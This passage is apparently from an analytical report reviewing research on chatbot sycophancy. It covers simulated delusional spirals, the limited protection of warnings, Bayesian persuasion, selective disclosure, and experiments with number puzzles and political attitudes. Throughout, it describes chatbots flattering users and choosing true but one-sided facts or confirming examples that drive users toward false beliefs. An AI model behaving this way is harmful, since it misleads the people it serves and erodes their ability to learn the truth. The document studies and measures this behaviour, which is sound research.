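If her assumption about the source is correct, however, there is a strict limit on how often she can be misled. The paper does not give this limit, and the derivation and conclusions here are this report's own analysis.

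Suppose that vaccines are safe and that the user knows the true probability of every report the chatbot might make, both if vaccines are safe and if they are dangerous. Each report multiplies her odds on "dangerous" by

P(report if dangerous) ÷ P(report if safe)

Because vaccines are in fact safe, each report occurs with probability P(report if safe). To find her average odds after the next round, multiply each possible result by this probability and add them up. P(report if safe) cancels, which leaves

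average new odds = current odds × (sum of P(report if dangerous) over all reports) = current odds

The sum is 1 because the chatbot has to report something. So if she starts at odds of 1:1, her average odds stay at 1 throughout the conversation, however the chatbot selects its facts.

If many such users each stop talking when their odds reach 99, which is 99% confidence in the falsehood, their average odds are still 1. If a fraction p of them have stopped, those users contribute at least 99p to the average, and nobody contributes less than zero. So 99p is at most 1, and p is at most 1/99, or about 1%. This is a case of Ville's inequality.

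The trusting user is within this limit when she talks to an impartial chatbot, because she correctly assumes that it is impartial. Her chance of a catastrophic spiral within 100 rounds is about 0.7%. When she talks to a fabricating sycophant that always flatters, her chance is 50 times the limit. She applies the same rule in both conversations, so the excess comes entirely from her mistaken belief about the chatbot.

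The warned user understands the chatbot's strategy but doesn't know π, so the derivation applies to her rate averaged over the values of π she considers possible. Her rate at a particular π can exceed 1/99, since she may trust supportive reports more than she should for that chatbot, but it must then be lower at other values to keep the average within 1/99. For instance, if her rate were 2% over half of the range, it could average no more than about 0.02% over the other half. In the combined test, this limit holds only if she knows the chatbot is factual.

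For the trusting user, the effect is large, and it shows that careful reasoning doesn't protect a person who misunderstands what the chatbot is doing. Many real users have this misunderstanding, including Torres, who took ChatGPT for a search engine. The effect on the warned user is much smaller. Sycophancy raises her risk above the baseline at some values of π, but on average the risk can't exceed the 1% limit that also applies to an honest source. Chandra and colleagues compare her to the judge in Bayesian persuasion, a result from economics in which a prosecutor raises a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

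The paper also describes its ideal users as an upper bound on how robust real people can be. That is reasonable for the warned user but not for the trusting one, because a person who reasons badly but pays little attention to chatbots would do better than the trusting user.

Later papers tend to leave out the size of the effects. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of whether chatbots encourage emotional attachment, cites the finding that preventing hallucinations and warning users are "insufficient safeguards". This is true in the sense that neither brings the risk down to the baseline, but in the model a warning reduces the risk from as much as one in two to around one in a hundred.

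The researchers argue that a rate of one in a hundred matters because chatbots have so many users. They quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". This is a fair reason to care about small effects, but the baseline has to be subtracted first. By the same arithmetic, an impartial chatbot would lead about 7 million of a billion trusting users to 99% confidence in a falsehood within 100 rounds, through bad luck alone.

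The limit also rises with the user's initial belief, because her average odds stay where they started. A user who begins 77% confident in the falsehood has odds of about 3.3:1, so her limit is about 3.4%. A trusting user with the same starting belief spirals catastrophically 57% of the time when talking to a factual sycophant that always flatters. A warning that the user fully understood would therefore most help the people at greatest risk.

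### What the warned user tells other people

In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) rebuilt the model and added a second person, who never uses the chatbot but talks to the user afterwards. In each of 120,465 simulated trials, the user spent 50 rounds with the chatbot and then 10 with this listener, who started out undecided.

In the second conversation, the user reports observations that reflect her own beliefs, without flattery or deception. Her observations are reassuring 60% of the time if she is certain that vaccines are safe, 50% if she is undecided, and 40% if she is certain that they are dangerous. The listener treats each observation as ordinary evidence.

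The first stage reproduced the earlier results for the trusting user and the fabricating sycophant. In it, 44.5% of users ended up at least 99% confident in the falsehood at π = 0.8, and 50.6% did at π = 1. This agreement makes a programming error in either study less likely, but it doesn't show whether their shared assumptions are right.

Konigsberg compared the effect on the listener when the user had talked to a sycophantic chatbot and when the user had talked to an impartial one. The listener's average confidence in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower with a fabricating sycophant with π = 1, and 1.6 points lower with a factual sycophant. Ten observations from someone certain of the truth would raise an undecided listener's confidence in the truth to about 65% on average, so a loss of 11.4 points is most of what the listener could have gained from the conversation.

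Fewer than 0.2% of warned users ended up 99% confident in the falsehood at any value of π. Yet after these users had talked to a fabricating sycophant, their listeners lost nearly as much as the listeners of trusting users (9.4 points against 9.8 at π = 0.8, and 9.8 against 11.4 at π = 1). Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the individual but does very little for the people around them.

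The effect on listeners depends almost entirely on users' average belief, which is about the same for trusting and warned users. After 50 rounds at π = 1, about half of the trusting users are close to certain of the truth and half of the falsehood, while the warned users are still near 50%. Konigsberg instead argues that a warned user's beliefs sound moderate, so the listener doesn't think to discount them, whereas a deluded user's claims would raise suspicion. The paper compares a warned user to someone who carries a disease without symptoms. But the simulated listener never discounts anybody, so this can't explain the result.

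The warned user mostly passes on her own lack of knowledge, so her listener ends up less well informed than if the chatbot had been impartial. Konigsberg counts this missing knowledge as distortion. The model also includes some real harm, because an undecided user still has to supply ten observations, and by chance most of them may point the wrong way. Outside the model, a person who had learned to distrust her chatbot could say that she doesn't know.

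Konigsberg detected no effect on the listener when the warning was combined with the truth constraint. Chandra and colleagues found that the combination still leaves some extra spirals, but the two results are compatible. Chandra and colleagues ran conversations for 100 rounds instead of 50, which gave users more time to reach 99%. They also counted everyone who reached it at any point, whereas Konigsberg looked only at final beliefs, and some users would have recovered by then.

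The effect on the listener is also an average, so a few extreme cases hardly change it. If one more warned user in every hundred ended up certain of the falsehood instead of the truth, the listener's average confidence would fall by only about 0.3 points. Konigsberg ran 800 trials for each value of π in the combined condition. Given the spread of beliefs implied by the paper's other results, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, too large to reliably detect even the 1.6-point effect found for trusting users with a factual sycophant.

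At several values of π, the user in the combined condition ended up closer to the truth than in the comparison case, by 0.5 to 2.6 points. This could reflect a small real gain, although Konigsberg attributes it to noise and argues that the true effect must be a small loss. A user who knows that her chatbot is factual and always flatters can learn more from it than from an impartial one. If she starts at 50% confidence in the truth, one report raises it to 52.6% on average, compared with 52.0% for a report from an impartial chatbot. She learns more because a contrary report means that both of the chatbot's facts went against her. The user in the simulation has to estimate π first, so she would gain less than this, if anything. Konigsberg recommends a larger study of this condition.

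### Warnings outside the model

The simulated warning is far more informative than any that real users get. It describes exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its responses, and the user draws every correct inference from it. Companies in the European Union have had to tell people since August 2026 that they are talking to an AI system, but, as PPC Land points out, this rule doesn't address how the system selects its responses. The familiar notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't address this either. It would prompt a user to check whether a fact was true, but not to ask which facts were missing.

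Real users may also fail to act on what they know. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite four studies of how people respond when they detect sycophancy. Some participants became more skeptical, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom people stop taking seriously. Others didn't mind, including one who described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The model doesn't represent users who notice the flattery and like it, because its simulated user only wants to know whether vaccines are safe.

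There is some evidence that people can reason as the warned user does. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how well AI agents resist bad advice, reviews research on humans. In one line of work, a Bayesian model that accounts for the adviser's motives best explained how people weigh advice. In another, however, listeners did not guard against speakers who anticipate how a listener will interpret them.

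That second weakness could matter a great deal, because the simulated chatbot chooses the report that would please a trusting user even when it is talking to a warned one. Companies train real chatbots on ratings from many people, some of them wary. Such training might produce subtler flattery. For example, a chatbot might disagree on minor points and so seem more independent when it supports the user on the main one. The simulations did not test how well a warning would work against that.

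The effect of a warning also depends on what it covers. Ghosh and colleagues represent an informed user as someone on whom flattery has almost no effect. In their equation, this removes the feedback from flattery but leaves the feedback from evidence the chatbot selects to match the user's beliefs. A user who ignored compliments but trusted every well-sourced fact would still be vulnerable to a factual sycophant.

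## How people mislead with true evidence

Chandra and colleagues compare their warned user to a judge, an example from a branch of economics that studies how far a speaker can mislead an audience without lying. This depends mostly on what the audience knows about how the speaker chose the evidence.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

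If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from a deliberately imprecise investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. This investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and it clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant therefore has a 30 in 60 chance of being guilty, just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

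Her beliefs are still right on average. She is certain of innocence in 40% of cases and thinks guilt 50% likely in the other 60%, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the true share of guilty defendants. The prosecutor gains because her verdict depends only on whether her belief in guilt reaches 50%. Stronger evidence wouldn't change a conviction, so he makes the incriminating result just strong enough to convict.

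He would gain very little with a stricter judge. If she required 99% confidence, he could get at most 30 ÷ 0.99, or about 30.3 convictions per 100 defendants, and an innocent defendant's risk would fall from 43% to 0.4%. A catastrophic spiral also requires 99% confidence, which is why a user who fully understands her chatbot rarely has one. Selecting evidence is much more useful to someone who only has to convince people that a claim is more likely true than false, such as a salesman whose customers will buy if they think the product will probably work.

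Unlike the prosecutor, the sycophantic chatbot does not argue for a fixed conclusion. As Chandra and colleagues point out, it only validates what the user has just said, and any firm belief she forms is a by-product. In a calculation from their settings, if a chatbot limited to true facts always reported whichever fact made vaccines look more dangerous, regardless of the user's opinion, more than 95% of trusting users would reach 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. The figure is at most 15% for a factual sycophant that always flatters. But a sycophant will support whatever false belief a user brings to it, while a chatbot with an agenda misleads people only about the subject of that agenda.

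### What an audience can learn from silence

The prosecutor has to choose his investigation before he knows the result, but a chatbot picks a fact after seeing what is available, which seems to give it more room to mislead. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of speaker, who knows the facts and can't lie about them but may leave some out. They found that under certain conditions he can't mislead anyone.

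Suppose every restaurant has an inspection score from 1 to 5, with each score equally common, and owners can display or hide their certificates. If diners assume that a restaurant with no certificate on display is average, a 3, then owners with a 4 or a 5 will display theirs. The hidden scores are now 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so owners with a 3 do better by displaying theirs too. The remaining hidden scores average 1.5, so owners with a 2 also display theirs. Only restaurants with a 1 still hide their certificates, so diners can tell every restaurant's score.

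This argument requires diners to know that every owner has a certificate and that nobody can forge one. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it fails when the audience doesn't know whether the speaker has any evidence. Suppose inspectors have visited only half of the restaurants, picked at random. An empty window might mean a bad score or no score. Owners with a 3 or more still display their certificates, but those with a 1 or a 2 can pass for uninspected. The average quality behind an empty window is about 2.6, so a restaurant with a 1 looks much better if its owner hides the score. A diner who understands this is right about empty windows on average, like the judge, but she can't tell which of those restaurants are bad.

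Real audiences do worse than this even when silence is easy to interpret. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be less skeptical. On average, their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, therefore urges policymakers to help customers understand "the sound of silence". Kamenica and Gentzkow cite a case in which American criminal law requires disclosure instead. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favors the accused.

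A chatbot user is in much the same position as Dye's audience and seldom gets the feedback that would help. If a chatbot mentions one patient's bad reaction to a vaccine but no large trial, the user can't tell whether it left one out or never found one. The warned user in the simulation has an easier task because she knows the chatbot chooses between exactly two facts in each round.

Misjudging how many facts the chatbot can choose from can undo the benefit of being warned that it flatters. Suppose a user knows that her chatbot is truthful and always flatters, and is so sure of the falsehood that she voices it every round. She believes the chatbot has two facts to choose from. If she is right, her odds on the falsehood typically shrink by about a tenth per round. If it actually has five, they grow by about a fifth, even though the number of facts is all she got wrong.

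### Real studies, selectively shared

In 1953, researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed tumors. That December, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to use science to counter such findings. They set up a research committee, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized research favorable to the industry and questioned the rest. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call this approach the "Tobacco Strategy", and Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modeled it in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*.

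Their model can be described using two medical treatments. The old one works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but scientists don't know at first whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, the scientists who favor the new treatment test it on a fixed number of patients and share their results with colleagues. Policymakers run no tests. They begin skeptical of the new treatment, hear from some of the scientists, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only those that happen to favor the old treatment.

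For many settings of the model, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Every study the policymakers saw was sound, but they made the same mistake as the trusting user.

The propagandist's success depends heavily on the size of the studies. Suppose that the new treatment works 55% of the time and that each study has 10 patients. A policymaker's belief depends on the number of successes minus the number of failures. Each study has one more success than failure on average, so 100 studies have a net 100 successes. But by chance, about 26 of them will have more failures than successes, with a net 79 or so failures among them. A policymaker who hears from half of the scientists gets a net 50 successes from them and a net 79 failures from the propagandist, so she moves towards the wrong conclusion.

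She would have to consult at least 79% of the scientists for the truth to prevail. The table gives this minimum for other study sizes, also calculated from the model's settings.

| Patients per study | Studies that favor the worse treatment | Scientists she must consult | Scientists she must consult if she ignores repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | All would not be enough | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 79% | 44% |
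| 100 | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The last two columns differ because a policymaker may receive the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues let the policymaker count it both times, reasoning that repetition makes evidence more influential in real life. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist could still mislead policymakers but had less effect, particularly on those who consulted many scientists.

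If policymakers consult a fixed number of scientists, a larger scientific community often leaves them worse off, because it produces more misleading results for the propagandist to share. The factual sycophant benefits in a similar way when it has more facts to choose from. With a fixed number of patients to divide up, policymakers do better if scientists run a few big studies than if they run many small ones.

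The researchers also modeled a company that runs its own studies and publishes only the favorable ones. It does best by making each study as small as possible. If it split 1,000 patients into 1,000 studies of one patient each, it could publish only the 450 or so in which the new treatment failed, making it seem that the treatment never works. But sharing other people's research is often more effective, since it costs little and doesn't carry the company's name. Both methods are less risky than outright fraud and make it unnecessary.

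Some of the tobacco industry's most useful evidence was about other causes of lung cancer. Its research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who had convincingly shown that asbestos causes the disease. His finding was correct, and it helped the companies because it drew attention to asbestos instead of cigarettes.

Selection can slow learning even when nobody intends to mislead. Another version of the model replaces the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study from each side in every round. The policymakers still move towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picks two studies at random. They learn at all only because the studies favoring the better treatment are stronger on average. In Chandra and colleagues' model, all facts are equally strong, so a chatbot that reported one fact from each side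 every round would teach the user nothing.

Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't establish that selective sharing delayed action on smoking, and they rely on Oreskes and Conway's history for that claim. The model's policymakers are also unusually trusting, since a real official might discount research from a tobacco company. But the arithmetic of small studies doesn't depend on the history, and it applies to any subject where individual results often point the wrong way.

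### Accurate headlines on Facebook

In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured the effect of misleading stories on real people. They wanted to know how much the links Americans saw on Facebook had discouraged them from getting a COVID-19 vaccine. They reasoned that a story's total effect depends on how persuasive it is to those who see it and how many people see it, so they estimated the two separately.

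To measure persuasion, researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some of them known misinformation, and tested how each affected people's intention to get vaccinated. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that one feature reliably predicted a headline's effect: how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. Iyer's *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (2024) notes that a headline did not lower intentions simply by being false.

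The researchers then used language-processing software and ratings from a separate group of people to predict the persuasive effect of the 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021, the first three months of the vaccine rollout. Facebook's data showed how many users had viewed each link.

According to *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

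The flagged links were more persuasive per view. They had only 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the 2.7 billion that all the vaccine links received, or one view for every 27 of Facebook's 233 million American users. An average loss of 0.05 points per user therefore implies a loss of about 1.3 points per view, close to the 1.5-point loss that false headlines caused in the experiment. The unflagged links did less damage per view, so their greater total effect must have come from having more views. They must have had more than 46 times as many as the flagged links, which would be over 400 million.

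One *Chicago Tribune* story had 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Its headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. The doctor had died of a rare clotting disorder, according to Your Local Epidemiologist's *How should we address stories of death after vaccination?* The article itself said the cause of death was uncertain, but MIT Sloan notes that most people who see a headline on social media probably never click on it.

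A newspaper could have found such a story even if the vaccine were perfectly safe. Suppose one healthy adult in 100,000 dies in any two-week period. If 10 million healthy adults were vaccinated, about 100 of them would die within two weeks by coincidence, and each death could produce an accurate and alarming headline. No newspaper would run a story about each of the 9,999,900 who survived. Allen gives a second example in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 presidential election was about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

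The 46-fold figure compares links that fact-checkers flagged with skeptical links that they didn't. Some of the unflagged links may have been false stories that nobody had checked, so the figure is not quite a comparison of truth with falsehood. Sites that the researchers rated as unreliable received 5.1% of all views, many more than the flagged links did. The estimate also extrapolates from 130 headlines to more than 13,000 and relies on what people said they intended to do. Spread over all users, 2.28 points would be about 5.3 million people, but the researchers roughly estimate that only 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the skeptical content.

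Even so, the gap is too large for these problems to reverse it easily. By the researchers' figures, blocking every flagged link on Facebook before anyone saw it would have prevented only about 2% of the combined effect of flagged and skeptical links. Rand advised journalists to ask whether a headline is "likely to cause inaccurate perceptions" as well as whether it is false. That test would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because the same true story could mislead a user who had already heard five like it and inform one who had heard only that vaccines are safe.

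## A number puzzle in which every example was true

Whether a true headline misleads a reader depends on what else she has read, and researchers can rarely find that out. In a laboratory puzzle, researchers control all the evidence. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to find the rule behind a sequence of numbers with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. About 6% found the rule when the chatbot chose its examples freely, compared with almost 30% when the examples were random.

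### Testing only the cases that fit

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sequences, and he told them whether each one followed the rule. The rule was that the numbers had to increase. Only six students announced the correct rule on their first try. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, most often "increasing intervals of two", and one never announced a rule.

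A student who suspects that the numbers go up by two tends to try 8-10-12. The answer is yes, but it would also have been yes if any increasing numbers were allowed. To learn something, she has to try a sequence that breaks her rule, such as 2-4-7. Of the 22 students who were wrong at first, 15 had never tried a sequence that conflicted with the ideas they had written down. The 22 had also tried fewer than four sequences on average before answering, compared with eight for the students who were right at first.

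Psychologists came to call this habit confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, preferred the term "positive test strategy", the tendency to test cases one expects to fit. They argued that it is often a good strategy and that its success depends on how the guess relates to the truth. The table uses their examples for someone who guesses "increasing by two".

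| True rule | The guess is | Sequences that would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | 2-4-7, which breaks the guess |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1-3-5, which fits the guess |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1-3-5, which fits the guess, or 4-6-2, which breaks it |

Batista and Griffiths used the last of these rules. A player who could propose her own sequences might have tried 1-3-5 and learned from the answer that her guess was wrong, but in their version the chatbot supplied the examples. An example that fits both the true rule and the player's guess can never show that the guess is wrong.

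### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths began with a theory of how such examples affect a rational person. In the theory, a chatbot takes the user's hypothesis and produces the kind of example one would expect if the hypothesis were true. The user assumes the example came from the real world.

Write p(h) for the user's confidence in a hypothesis h, and p(d | h) for the probability of seeing example d if h is true. Suppose that many users start with the same beliefs and that each states one hypothesis, h*, choosing in proportion to her confidence. The chatbot draws an example using p(d | h*), and the user updates by Bayes' rule:

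new p(h) = p(h) × p(d | h) ÷ p(d)

Here p(d) is how often she expects to see d, which is the sum of p(h) × p(d | h) over all the hypotheses. It is also how often the chatbot actually produces d across all the users, because they state each hypothesis in proportion to their confidence in it. To find the average new belief, multiply each possible result by p(d) and add them up. The p(d) cancels, which leaves

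average new p(h) = p(h) × (sum of p(d | h) over all examples) = p(h)

The average belief therefore stays the same. The calculation doesn't include the true state of the world, so the users as a group cannot learn anything about it.

Each individual still becomes more certain. Each example multiplies her odds on h* against a rival hypothesis h by p(d | h*) ÷ p(d | h). Because the examples come from h*, the logarithm of this ratio is positive on average whenever the two hypotheses predict different examples. In the vaccine simulation's terms, an undecided user who says that vaccines are dangerous would move on average from 50% to 52% confidence that they are dangerous, and one who says they are safe would move to 48%, so the two changes cancel out.

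Chandra and colleagues' factual sycophant instead picks from facts that the world has already produced. The two chatbots are about equally misleading to a user who voices the falsehood. By a calculation from the simulation's settings, a user who voices the truth gets a misleading fact 40% of the time from a chatbot that draws from her hypothesis, but only 16% of the time from the factual sycophant, so some information about the world still reaches her. Given enough rounds, about half of undecided users would reach 99% confidence in the falsehood with a chatbot that draws from their hypotheses, compared with about 15% with the factual sycophant.

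The theory doesn't require the examples to be true. A chatbot that drew examples from the hypothesis that vaccines are dangerous might have to invent a hospital story. The number puzzle avoids this problem because many sequences fit both a player's wrong guess and the real rule.

### One player's session

Players saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule. They made guesses and rated how likely each was to be right, and the chatbot gave them more sequences.

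Suppose a player guesses "increases by two" and the chatbot has instructions to confirm her guess. It shows her 8-10-12, then 20-22-24 in the next round. Both are genuine examples of the rule. But the chatbot would have found sequences that matched her guess whether the guess was right or wrong, so they would not make her more confident if she knew how the chatbot chose them.

A player who thinks 8-10-12 was chosen at random should reason differently. If the numbers run from 1 to 100, only 96 sequences fit her rule that they increase by two, while 125,000 fit the real rule of three even numbers. A random draw would produce 8-10-12 with probability 1/96 under her rule and 1/125,000 under the real one. This one example should therefore multiply her odds on her own rule, against the real one, by about 1,300, which would make her almost certain of the wrong answer.

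If the examples were random, she might see 58-12-40, which would rule out her guess. Only about one in 2,600 random sequences of even numbers increases by two, so she would be extremely unlikely to keep believing it.

### Who found the rule

Batista and Griffiths compared five versions of the chatbot.

| Condition | Examples the player saw | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
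| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the player's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Chosen by a chatbot with instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the player's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Chosen by GPT-5.1 in its ordinary state | 5.9% |

Between the first and third rounds, players' confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points in the confirming condition and 5.4 points with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming condition and 56.8 points in the random condition.

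The design ensured that every example obeyed the true rule in the random, disconfirming and confirming conditions, but it did not ensure this for the default chatbot. If a player guessed "increases by two", the default chatbot could easily offer 3-5-7, which fits the guess but breaks the rule. A player who took that for a true example would have been misled. Batista and Griffiths write in general terms that the model selected valid examples. The confirming condition is therefore safer evidence about true examples, while the default condition is better evidence about what people get from an ordinary chatbot.

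The large difference in discovery rates is between the random-example condition and all the others. More people dropped out of the random condition, which could have inflated its success rate if struggling players left. But dropout can't plausibly explain the whole difference. Even counting every dropout as a failure, there would have to be four dropouts for every player who finished to bring the rate down from 29.5% to the default chatbot's 5.9%.

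Players in the confirming and disconfirming conditions did not differ significantly in how often they discovered the rule. The observed gap was 5.7 points, and with roughly 100 players in each condition, chance alone would often produce a gap of four points or more. A player who learns that her guess is wrong doesn't thereby learn the right rule. After seeing 4-8-12 she will give up "increases by two", but she may switch to "multiples of the first number", which several of Wason's students also announced. Random examples do more than refute the guess, because they vary in every respect except that they all fit the rule.

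The evidence on confidence is stronger. The confirming and disconfirming conditions differed by 30 points, and most of that gap remained among players who never found the rule. These players became 10.5 points more confident in their wrong guesses after seeing confirming examples and 15.8 points less confident after seeing disconfirming ones.

### Why the default chatbot did so badly

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved like one instructed to confirm. The two chatbots did have similar effects on players. Confidence did not differ significantly between the conditions, and in a further test the discovery rates were equivalent to within 11.9 percentage points. That margin is wide when the default rate is only 5.9%, since a rate of 17% would also have fallen within it. The estimated difference was smaller, between −3.4 and 8.2 points, but similar results don't prove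 that the two chatbots chose their examples in the same way.

The results also don't prove that the default chatbot was trying to please. One explanation Batista and Griffiths offer is that a model may interpret a request for help with a stated guess as a request for examples of it. If a player writes that she thinks the numbers go up by two, a matching sequence is a reasonable reply to what she seems to want. Training on human ratings could produce the same reply, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

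Language models also favor matching examples when they have no user to please. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models play Wason's game themselves, with various hidden rules. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, proposed about four sequences that fitted its current guess for every one that didn't, and found the rule in 11% of games. Models that tested their guesses more critically tended to do better.

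Instructions can change this habit. In one prompt, Jhaveri and colleagues told the models to take a property of their last sequence and construct a new sequence with the opposite property. In another, they asked for two rules, one for the sequences that fitted and one for those that didn't, which had also helped human players. With these prompts, the average discovery rate of the six models that reason at length before answering rose from 42% to 56%. The prompts helped the other five models less reliably, and the two-rule prompt made some of them worse.

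Some newer models have less of the habit to begin with. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words, so that a model might see three vertebrates and have to discover that the hidden category was "animal". GPT-5.2-Chat, slightly later than the model Batista and Griffiths used, chose examples that fitted its guess only 27% of the time and found the category in 75% of games. Models without extended reasoning did so 66% to 82% of the time and found the category in at most 41% of games.

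These results make it less likely that the default chatbot's behavior was an unavoidable limit of the technology, although a model that can look for counterexamples for itself won't necessarily offer them to a user who has stated an opinion. The results also suggest an easy experiment that would help separate the explanations. The default chatbot would get the same task, but the player would explicitly ask for a valid sequence that might prove her wrong.

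### From a narrow rule to a delusion

Batista and Griffiths's players seem to have made the same mistake as the simulation's trusting user, since examples chosen to match their guesses made them more confident. But their confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming condition, much less than that of a perfectly trusting reasoner, who would have become almost certain after one example. Part of the reason may be that the players started out fairly confident, which left limited room for their ratings to rise. Ratings in the random condition fell by an average of 56.8 points, so their average must have started at least that high.

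The fivefold difference in discovery probably overstates how much an impartial chatbot could help people with real questions. In the puzzle, one random example almost always refutes the wrong rule. An impartial fact in the vaccine simulation is far weaker evidence, and real evidence on a disputed question may be weaker still. A player who sees no random examples therefore loses far more useful evidence than a reader who misses one headline.

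Three rounds are also too few to show a spiral, and confidence rose only slightly between the first round and the third. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that invented examples on purpose, so it can't show how much a truth constraint helps.

The players' mistake was also mild. Someone who believes that the numbers must increase by two is wrong about the rule but right that 20-22-24 follows it. Players readily gave up their guesses when random examples contradicted them, whereas Brooks kept his theory for three weeks despite repeated doubts. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the stakes were low and that deep-seated political or social beliefs may be harder to shift. But they add that the effect could be stronger on these subjects, because companies train their models heavily to avoid giving offense.

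## Experiments on political views and conspiracy theories

Two groups of researchers have tested whether chatbots can shift beliefs about subjects such as gun control and the Kennedy assassination, which people usually care about more than a rule for three numbers. Their results seem to conflict on whether facts protect users or harm them. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting one-sided facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that chatbots could persuade people of conspiracy theories, but that telling one of the chatbots to be accurate cut the effect by almost two thirds.

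### One-sided facts and validation

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design of three experiments that Rathje and colleagues ran with 3,285 people in total. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then gave the ratings again. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their view, and another to a "disagreeable" chatbot instructed to question it. A third group got GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and asked 1,019 people about abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

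*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

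The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others only validated or disagreed. Among people who received facts, those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than those with the disagreeable one. Among people who received no facts, there was no detectable difference in extremity between the two groups. Validation did affect how much people enjoyed the conversation.

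This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the sycophantic chatbot. In the earlier figures, the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 points and the other chatbot lowered it by 2.28, so almost half of the gap may have come from people hearing the other side.

Research on talking people out of conspiracy theories found a similar contrast. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered it by only 3.8 points. So facts seem to account for most of the persuasion, whether people end up closer to the truth or further from it.

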